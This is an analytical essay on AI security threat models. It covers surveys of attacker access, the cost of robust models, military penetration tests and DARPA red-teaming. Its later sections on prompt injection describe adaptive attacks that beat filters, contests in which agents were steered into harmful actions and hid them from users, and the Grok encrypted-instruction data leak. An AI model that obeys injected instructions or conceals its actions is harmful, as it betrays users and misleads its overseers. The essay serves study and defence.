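*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in published attacks. About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could submit inputs to their model and see its outputs, but not access the training data or the model itself. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to any of these. Only 4.1% reported the access needed for a white-box evasion attack,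 while 34.6% reported the access needed for a black-box one.

Of the 11 black-box evasion attacks in the comparison, 8 needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 37% of the respondents allowed no queries, around 16% allowed fewer than 100, and around 16% set no limit. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against roughly a quarter of the systems.

In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, but at most about 11% of respondents took that large a share from public sources. Grosse and colleagues therefore called for more research on attacks that poison less of the data. Souly and colleagues later found that poisoning a tiny share of the training text was enough, which partly answers this objection. For language models trained on public text, poisoning enough of the data may not be much of an obstacle.

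These survey figures describe access that owners knowingly give to outsiders, and about a fifth to a quarter of the relevant answers were incomplete. The figures don't cover intruders who steal the model or employees who misuse it, and Grosse and colleagues say the real threat may be higher.

Eykholt, who was lead author on the stop-sign experiments, has since criticised researchers for assuming too readily that attackers have such access. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) discusses a published attack on a model that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attack's designers assumed that a doctor or nurse could know the model fully and know much or all of the access log. An average week's log held 82,498 entries, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. An IT worker might have the necessary access,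 but could then bypass the model entirely.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether a defender could notice an attacker sending test queries to a model. A common black-box attack took an average of 63 queries to fool a standard image classifier. Successive queries were very similar, so the team added a program that looked for near-duplicates among the last 50 queries. It detected the attacker before the attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials. Attackers can hide their test queries among harmless ones, but this takes more time and they have to guess how far back the program looks.

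Such monitoring does not stop an attacker who owns a copy of the model or practises on a good stand-in. Kaspersky's researchers found this when they tested their company's own malware detector. They sent it descriptions of files, used its answers to train a stand-in, and computed changes that fooled both the stand-in and the original. The laboratory method can therefore work on a commercial product when the service answers freely.

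### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model, meaning one that an attacker can't easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and the robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

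They support this with a simple calculation. Suppose a normal model is right on a share A of ordinary inputs, and a share p of all inputs are attacks, which always fool it. A robust model loses z of its accuracy but handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If every mistake costs the same, the two models do equally well when

z = pA

If the undefended model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, before counting the extra cost of training.

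The result changes greatly if mistakes under attack cost more than ordinary ones. If they cost k times as much, the same reasoning gives

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, z is about 48 percentage points, so even a very inaccurate robust model would be the better choice. If attacks are a hundred times rarer, at one input in 10,000, z falls back to about 0.94 points. When attacks are rare, the choice depends roughly on their frequency multiplied by how much more harm they do.

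Raff and colleagues recognise that costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank may recover money from an honest borrower its model wrongly approved, but not from a criminal who has moved the money abroad. They make explicit exceptions for banks, for companies whose models go into other companies' products, and for governments, whose adversaries include states with enormous resources.

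The calculation also fits military systems badly because p is hard to estimate for them. Raff and colleagues suggest finding an upper limit for p by checking a random sample of the model's outputs. This works for a bank that receives fraudulent applications every day, but it would reveal little about an enemy who, as Comiter expects, saves an attack for an important moment. Even years of clean samples would not rule out a single attack timed for when a mistake would do the most harm.

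The paper also points out that attackers of ordinary companies usually have an easier route than manipulating a model's inputs. Someone who has broken into a hospital and wants to change a diagnosis can edit the patient's record instead of computing a subtle change to a scan. An attacker with full knowledge of a model has often stolen it in a conventional break-in, so a robust model is a second line of defence behind ordinary computer security. The paper recommends cheaper measures, such as cryptographic signatures on training examples, which reveal later tampering. A signature can't show whether an example was already poisoned when the developer collected it, so it would not have stopped the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The paper's judgement that poisoning has a probability close to zero looks too confident for models trained on public web pages.

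### Autonomous weapons and attacks through their software

The case for taking attacks on military AI more seriously rests partly on a different kind of attack, cyber operations against the weapons themselves. Vignard (2017) examines these in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Greater autonomy requires better sensors and more capable software, including software that interprets the weapon's surroundings and chooses a response, and this gives an intruder more to interfere with. Vignard distinguishes weaknesses that conventional weapons already have, and that autonomy can make worse, from those that are unique to autonomous weapons or especially acute in them.

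She also writes that different officials discussed autonomous weapons and cyber operations in different UN forums, with almost no overlap, and warns that they could neglect how the technologies interact. In 2016, however, the states negotiating on autonomous weapons noted that the risks from cyber operations needed further consideration.

Removing the operator could also delay the discovery of an attack. In RAND's scenario, people check only the objects that the models report, so nobody sees the ones the models miss. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update can take hours once the defenders have a fix, but say that the time needed to notice an attack varies widely, depending partly on luck and on how often people make spot checks. A drone operator watching the video might see a truck that the software failed to mark. If nobody watches, the owners may learn of the failure only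 from its consequences, and they would still have to distinguish an attack from an ordinary error. Vignard observes that automated defences in network security already respond too fast for people to follow in real time.

RAND's findings don't contradict this, because the team excluded intrusions. A patch's failure above 100 feet is not evidence that an enemy who can replace the model file would also fail. The two sides disagree more directly about what an intruder would want. Zhang and colleagues stress that someone inside a network could do more destructive things than fool a model, though they recognise that an intruder could also manipulate data subtly and remain there. Destroying a system would alert its owner, so a state that wants an advantage for months might prefer to make the recogniser miss one type of vehicle and leave everything else working.

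## Penetration tests of weapons and military software

An intruder who wants a military recogniser to miss one type of vehicle must first get into the software around it. The US Department of Defense has teams that attempt such break-ins on its own weapons, often late in development, so that the makers can fix what the teams find. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, gives a detailed public account of their results in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018).

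The tests covered weapons software in general. None of GAO's examples involves a trained model, so they don't show how easily an attacker could fool one. But they help fill a gap in the case for attacks through software, because the Pentagon's testers found out how hard it was to get the access that Smith and Ingram assumed the attacker has.

### Results of the tests from 2012 to 2017

GAO's auditors read test reports on selected weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. They also interviewed the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and staff from nine weapons programmes. GAO uses "weapon systems" to mean large purchases such as aircraft, ships, combat vehicles, radios and satellites. To keep the report unclassified, the auditors named no system and made some examples vague.

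Nearly all the major programmes that went through these tests had flaws that could keep the weapon from doing its job. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day.

Test results could depend on the attacker's initial access. The Pentagon calls someone with neither an account nor physical access a remote user. A near-sider has no account but can get close to the equipment, like a visitor touring a ship, and an insider has both an account and physical access. One weapon satisfactorily kept out remote users but not near-siders or insiders. If the reconnaissance drone had the same weakness, a cleaner in the hangar could break into it even though a hacker abroad could not.

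Testers often needed little skill to get from first access to control of a system. They guessed one administrator's password in nine seconds. On several weapons, the developers had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, so the testers looked it up on the internet. Another system gave users only the permissions their role required but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them.

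A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time it takes to break a password is a poor measure of security, because an attacker prepared to spend months or years on a weapon doesn't care whether that step takes hours or days. GAO kept the nine-second case only to show how easily the team got in.

Once inside, one team took over the operators' terminals, so it could watch their screens live and manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

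Scanning, a basic step in which an attacker's software checks which parts of a system respond, caused parts of some systems to shut down. One test ended after a scan because of safety concerns. Swire (2018), in *Summary*, a digest of GAO's report for the legal website Lawfare, describes a scan that crashed an entire system, but GAO's own wording does not go that far.

Operators often didn't notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and operators missed another team that was deliberately "noisy". One weapon's intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. When testers rebooted another system to imitate a denial-of-service attack, the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Several systems logged the testers' activity, but nobody read the logs.

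Detecting the testers did not always help the operators. In one test, the operators tried to block the testers, who easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

The programme offices already knew about some of the flaws. On one weapon, they had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control. Officials told GAO that they had worked out a solution but had not put it in place because of contractor error.

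### Objections to the tests

Many programme officials believed that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been tested. They cited the security controls they had installed, and several added that weapons typically have no direct connection to the internet. GAO replied that weapons have other points of entry, such as radio and radar receivers. Swire notes that an attacker can also use a flash drive or compact disc to reach a system with no network connection.

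Some officials whose systems had been tested called the results unrealistic. Staff on one programme complained that the testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. Staff on another said that the testers had asked for design details, and so relied on the programme office to point them to the weak spots. The test organisations and the NSA dismissed these complaints, saying that real adversaries don't face the testers' deadlines and budgets, and that giving testers information lets them imitate moderate to advanced opponents.

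This is a reasonable answer if the opponent is a state that can spend years on one weapon. But a tester who starts with the design documents shows only what an attacker could do after getting them, not how hard they would be to get. The hour that the two testers needed may therefore correspond to the last hour of a long operation. GAO doesn't say how much they knew beforehand.

The tests probably missed a great deal. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Because time was short, teams looked for the easiest way in rather than for every flaw. Most teams imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. The tests generally left out industrial control systems, which might run a ship's engines or fire suppression, and did not cover counterfeit parts.

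One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the test team was not allowed to attack. A real adversary would not have followed that rule, and a supply-chain attacker might well have started with that network. GAO concluded that the flaws the Pentagon knew about were probably a small part of the total.

That conclusion is about the number of flaws, and it doesn't show that weapons in service are as weak as those tested. GAO warns that each finding holds only for the date of the test, and developers could fix the flaws before the weapons reached the troops. They didn't always do so, and one weapon still had 19 uncorrected flaws.

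### What carries over to weapons that use AI

Most of what the testers did to ordinary weapons would also work on the reconnaissance drone. An intruder who controls the operator's terminal can remove a tank from the screen even though the model still recognises it, and he doesn't need to know how to compute an adversarial example to do so.

A break-in can also make evasion easier, because an intruder who steals the model can test attacks on it directly instead of on a substitute. A team that can download 100 gigabytes could copy a typical image recogniser, which is many times smaller.

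The operators mistook a deliberate reboot for another crash, which also lends some support to Comiter's argument that an attack on a model would look like poor performance. However, the tests don't show that anyone has carried out such an attack.

Nearly all of the tested programmes had at least one serious software flaw, but that share can't be used to estimate how many military AI models an enemy could fool. Nobody in GAO's examples tried to fool a model with a printed patch or an altered radar echo. A weapon could pass every penetration test and still have a recognition model that fails on an unfamiliar pattern.

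### Testing since 2018

The GAO tests are now old, and the weapons in them were designed under older rules. Until around 2014 the Pentagon concentrated its cybersecurity work on office networks and similar systems, and test officials recalled that many people in the department didn't believe cybersecurity applied to weapons. In 2015 the Pentagon began requiring new weapons to keep their critical functions working during a cyberattack. GAO expected that weapons designed under the new requirements could take many years to reach operational tests.

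Many of the weapons now in service probably predate the change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for a major programme to deliver a capability at more than 12 years, so a programme that began in 2015 and took that long would deliver in 2027. Updating weapons already in service is also slow. Staff on one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months.

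The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon office that oversees these tests across the armed forces. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, calls for significant and sustained investment in test facilities. He wants testers to be able to imitate enemy systems that use AI and other new technologies. He also wants them to start earlier, when cyber flaws are much cheaper and easier to fix, and to use more data from contractors' own tests. Starting earlier could keep programmes from reaching their final tests with old flaws uncorrected. A disadvantage of relying on contractors' data is that a weapon's maker has an interest in the result.

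Quade writes that testing complex weapons takes deep expertise in many technical fields, but his office has lost much of its staff. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its workforce and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The remaining action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach the troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

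The officers also worried that the armed forces could avoid some tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for buying weapons that should take no more than five years. GAO reports this concern but does not say that it has happened. Use of the route is growing, and the Pentagon plans to invest at least $49 billion in 23 of its most expensive programmes that use it.

The evidence on the staff cuts comes largely from people whose workload grew, although GAO accepted that the cuts had reduced oversight. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. With a smaller central office, fewer outsiders check whether penetration tests were adequate, but the number of tests won't necessarily fall, because the armed forces have test organisations of their own.

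### The Army's battlefield network

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a recent example of military software with built-in AI. It combines information from soldiers, vehicles and sensors into a single picture for commanders. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer provides computers and storage. The data layer gives all the applications a common source of information, partly through AI and machine-learning services. The top layer contains the applications that soldiers use.

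Most of NGC2 is ordinary equipment. Of the $3.3 billion the Army requested for it in fiscal 2026, $1.7 billion was for the transport layer and $140 million for the data layer. An attacker therefore has many targets besides the AI, though an attack on any layer could affect what the AI receives or what happens to its answers.

Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Microsoft and the data analysis company Palantir. It announced that the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an official in the Army's information office who was responsible for authorising the prototype, described its security in an internal memo. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, first reported the memo. Reuters also obtained it, and BNN Bloomberg published the Reuters story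 as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo*.

Chiulli wrote that any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted third-party applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws that the Army still had to assess. Because an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access", Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as a very high risk. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) also quotes Chiulli's complaint about a seeming "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

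These findings are worse in one respect than those GAO described in 2018. Several of the older weapons at least logged the testers' activity, even if nobody read the logs. Without a log, investigators might never establish whether there had been an intruder or what the intruder had done. If an intruder altered the information an AI service used, the Army might notice only the bad recommendation that resulted.

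The memo describes vulnerabilities rather than a successful break-in, so it is weaker evidence than GAO's tests. Some of the 200 flaws not yet assessed may turn out to be harmless or impossible to reach. The lack of access controls is more significant because a single disloyal soldier, or anyone with one stolen password, could have reached everything without an exploit.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir's spokesperson said that no vulnerabilities had been found in the Palantir platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the process had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and mitigate them.

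None of these replies disputes what Chiulli found in early September. Palantir's reply is consistent with all of the findings, because the memo criticised the system as a whole and other companies' applications. According to the headline on Collins's article, the Army "immediately" resolved the risks, but Garciga's statement is more modest. A mitigation can reduce a risk without removing its cause. Still, internal reviewers ought to find such problems at the early prototype stage, as the Army's reviewer did.

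The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Congress was considering withholding half the programme's funds until it had sufficient proof that the system worked. An Army evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026 noted progress with AI applications. According to GAO's account of that evaluation, later tests would review the system's vulnerabilities and its ability to survive emerging threats, so part of the security work remained to be done five months after the memo.

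In late July about 10,000 soldiers used NGC2 in a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes NGC2 as having more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, built around Anduril's Lattice software. Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers can use it, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command had assessed the system's defences alongside the tests over the previous year.

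During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios doesn't report what they concluded. The Army can now see and isolate at least some suspicious activity, but this episode is not evidence of an attack.

These measures directly address Chiulli's complaint about unvetted applications. The officials' statements to Axios leave unclear whether a user can still open information above his clearance, and how completely the system records what he does. They did describe changes to the login. An earlier version made troops repeatedly type long, complex passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, and commanders pushed the vendors to let troops log in once, with other security checks running in the background. This was probably sensible, since people tend to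 get around security measures they find unbearable. But a tablet that stays logged in is also more useful to an enemy who captures it, unless the background checks detect him.

The more visible problems in the desert were ordinary faults rather than attacks. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that equipment overheated and lost its connection fairly often. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others, according to Axios, kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use the tablets. Such faults matter for security because users who expect the network to drop out may not notice when someone brings it down deliberately. The operators who ignored the testers' reboot had also come to expect faults. But soldiers who still keep a paper map or a whiteboard can carry on for a while without the system.

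The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), a statement of 29 July, declared the prototype phase over and NGC2 ready for wider use, although the commander of the division that tested it called it "functional but not optimized". By then the Army had picked Anduril to lead the common data layer under a contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years. Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a rival version with another division, would help deploy Anduril's product. A common data layer lets the Army fix a flaw once for all units, but an unfixed flaw could expose every unit that uses it. Comiter had a similar worry about shared training data.

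GAO reported on 20 August that the Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal 2032, but had no detailed schedule or full cost estimate. A month later, Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that a first corps was replacing an older network with NGC2.

### DARPA's tests of AI on the battlefield

GAO's tests and the NGC2 memo both concern the software around a model, while the laboratory experiments mostly concern the model alone. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, is trying to test the model and its surrounding software together in a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER).

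DARPA explains the reasons for the programme in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*. It writes that the Pentagon has only a limited ability to assess AI in deployed military systems for weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. Researchers have confirmed the theoretical risks of data poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft, but nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. The risks on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) adds that in most demonstrations the researchers had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

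DARPA had a reason to stress the gap because it had a programme to justify, but its description fits the earlier evidence. Even the RAND team's outdoor trial with a Jeep used only one type of sensor, and the team had full knowledge of the detectors. If the risks are unknown, they may also turn out to be small.

Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, thinks that testers have concentrated too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other places to attack, including the surroundings that the sensors observe, the sensors themselves, and the data links. He is particularly interested in combinations of different attacks. DARPA quotes him as saying that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could use them "to cause real harm on the battlefield". An attacker could, for example, steal a drone's model through a weak password and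 then design a decoy that fools it. Testers would have to try both steps to learn whether the whole attack works, because if they tested only the model, they would have to assume that an attacker could steal it.

DARPA asked for SABER proposals in March 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) reports that the agency wanted physical, cyber and electronic warfare techniques as well as attacks on the AI itself. The targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

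The plan has four stages over about two years. After four months of preparation, the attackers, known as the red team, spend nine months on four exercises against self-driving off-road vehicles. The exercises establish how well the red team and the defenders perform at the outset, and the red team uses each result to improve its methods. The third stage repeats the process with drones. In the last stage, the staff write up the tactics and procedures so that others can use them.

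DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) contains some of the rules. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. One bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough. DARPA replied that the red team would need to consider effects on multiple sensors, which is harder than the task in most of the patch experiments. Another bidder asked whether a group that specialised only in hacking software could compete. DARPA said it could, because the agency would combine several groups into one red team.

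DARPA will also give the attackers different amounts of information about the system to see how much it helps them. This could help settle the disagreement in GAO's report. If a team with little information does almost as well as one with the full design, officials can no longer dismiss a bad result by saying the testers knew too much. If it does far worse, secrecy is a more useful defence than RAND's experiment with small pictures suggested.

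No results from SABER appear to be public yet. Proposals were due in May 2025, so even if the programme started at once, it would run until about the middle of 2027. Its results will apply most directly to vehicles and drones that navigate on their own, which the Army wants to use for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, among other tasks. An attack that makes a supply truck take the wrong track may not work on a model that identifies targets.

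Bastian says companies have continued to develop red teaming for generative AI and large language models, but have not focused on the older kinds of machine learning that military vehicles use.

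## Security tests of commercial AI assistants and agents

Commercial language models have had far more public testing than the vehicles in SABER. Anyone can open an account with an AI assistant and try to deceive it. One contest with cash prizes drew about 1.8 million attempts in a month. Most of these tests measure how easily an attacker can fool a model through the text it receives, a technique called prompt injection.

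### How instructions get in with the data

When someone asks an assistant to summarise an email from a supplier, the software around the model joins the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, to the user's request and the email, in that order. It splits this text into word fragments and feeds them to the model as a single sequence. The model produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. If the continuation has the form of a command to a tool, such as a web browser, the software carries it out.

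Markers in the sequence show where each part begins, and developers train their models to follow the system prompt and treat the email as information. But an attacker can try to imitate the markers, and training only makes the model more likely to respond correctly. The developer also can't make the model ignore the email, because the model needs its contents to write a good summary.

Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the language programs use to send them commands. An attacker types part of a command into a form, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) goes further and says that the models are incapable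 of solving the root causes of prompt injection.

An injected instruction can steal data if the assistant has access to private information, reads text from strangers and has some way to send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. An assistant that reads email and browses the web meets all three by design, so its developer can't remove one without making the product less useful. An attacker who wants the agent to delete files or make a payment doesn't need it to be able to send data out.

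### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

One remedy is a filter, usually a second trained model that labels incoming text as safe or unsafe. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four filters and eight other published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell language models.

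The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or against automated methods not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, who change their approach to suit the defence. In one of their methods, a language model proposes many variants of an attack, a program scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round.

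| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task a second time with a harmless request and compares the tools used | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

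On the older, fixed attacks, Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% and MetaSecAlign 2%.

The filters failed partly because many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many genuine ones. In a mailbox with 10,000 emails and a single attack, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of genuine emails would produce about 100 false alarms. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

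The percentages are the share of test tasks on which a determined attacker eventually succeeded after a long search, so they are a poor guide to the chance that any one message gets through. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for the filters, the filter's confidence score after each try. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take.

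Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. This helps if most attackers behave like the phishing criminals whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied. But people can be harder to stop than automated searches. In one contest, over 500 participants collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

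### Two public contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a contest with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, attackers tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. In another, they tried to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a customer even though it had been told the customer was 14. Software judged the entries, and experts heard appeals.

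The 1.8 million attempts produced over 62,000 violations of the agents' rules (about 3.4%), and every model failed repeatedly. The organisers prefer to count successes per user session, which gives an average of 12.7%. Direct attacks, typed into the chat, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect attacks, planted in material that the agent read, succeeded in 27.1%. The difference was largest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action: direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect attacks in 36.8%. These results suggest that indirect attacks were more effective, but the comparison was not controlled because participants chose where to spend their effort.

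The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in close to 100%. All of these attacks had already worked on some model, so the figures apply to an attacker who starts with a similar collection.

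*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that tested only indirect attacks. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final answer. For example, an agent sorting a mailbox might mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and then give the user a normal-looking summary that leaves out the deadline.

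The participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents took harmful actions more often than this, because these figures exclude most of the cases in which the agent revealed the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. More robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took it in 1% to 3% of attempts and hid it in a quarter to a half of those.

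Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger who emails someone's assistant normally has neither advantage. The two contests also used different models, goals and ways of counting, so the lower rates in the second are not evidence of progress. The team made a more informative comparison by re-running 2,679 successful attacks on two Google models, where 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

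### Why a low success rate can be unsafe

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 0.5% success rate measured for Opus 4.5, the probability is about 39% over 100 attempts and exceeds 50% at the 139th. An attempt may take no more effort than sending an email, and Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day.

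Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose 2% of attack texts work half the time and the rest never work, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who sends 100 different texts has the 63% chance of at least one success calculated above, but an attacker who sends one randomly chosen text 100 times has only about a 2% chance, because that text probably never works. Dziemian and colleagues found some support for this. When they repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, far more than the average for new attempts.

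If a popular product runs 100,000 people's assistants on the same model and all of them receive the same randomly chosen text, the same calculation gives a 98% chance of no victims and a 2% chance of about 50,000. The average across these outcomes is about 1,000 victims, or 1% of users.

The attempts were also not independent, because participants learned as they went. Against several models, successes became more frequent somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found a method that worked and were reusing it. One group of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker could practise on a robust model and then turn to weaker ones. But none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models,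 worked on Opus 4.5.

A defender can make later attempts less likely to succeed by blocking the sender or by looking for near-duplicates of earlier attempts, as Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues did with image queries. The formula is therefore most useful to an attacker who can vary his texts without anyone noticing the failures.

### What developers' figures measure

Developers publish system cards or technical reports with their new models, and some now use a recurring contest run by Gray Swan to test for prompt injection. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest, which had been held six times by August 2026. Attackers try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. Reflection also entered Beam in a three-week contest that it is sponsoring with other developers. In that contest, attackers target production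 agent software, where a developer's other safeguards can affect the result.

A success rate in such a document depends heavily on what its author counts. Within a single study, Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of live attempts, in 2.5% of the re-run attacks, and at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The first figure is the most relevant to a single unknown message, while the last better indicates what many skilled people can achieve with time. A developer that reported only one of these figures would be accurate but give a very incomplete picture.

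Even complete figures wouldn't show how often real attackers try this, because contest participants attack simulated accounts for prizes. Several of the companies whose models are tested help pay for the event, but Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants in both contests, so they couldn't easily single out one company's model.

### Flaws in AI browsers, Grok and Copilot

Researchers have also attacked complete products, usually in their own accounts. AI browsers are an obvious target because the agent reads web pages written by strangers while the user is logged in to other services. Harper (2026), in *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data*, reported on 1 July that the security company LayerX had built a web page that could take over the agents in ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude plugin for Chrome.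 By then only OpenAI had fixed its product, Atlas. The attack was less likely to succeed by chance because the user had to ask the agent to play a game on the malicious page. Harper describes a proof of concept and names no victims.

The attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, required less from the user. Adversa AI, a security company, found that a user who asked Grok to summarise a prepared web page could have data stolen without clicking on anything or seeing a warning. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* lists the data as the user's name, rough location, subscription level and prompts from that conversation. The page contained encrypted instructions, which Grok decrypted with its own tools. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that filters typically scan incoming text without decrypting it, so they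 could not read the instructions.

Adversa told xAI about the flaw on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce the leak on 19 August. Gridinsoft calls it a controlled proof of concept, not a confirmed mass breach, so this too is evidence of a weakness rather than of actual attacks. According to Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, xAI had closed a ticket about a similar, earlier leak because it saw no practical impact, although three volunteers had reproduced that leak on the first try.

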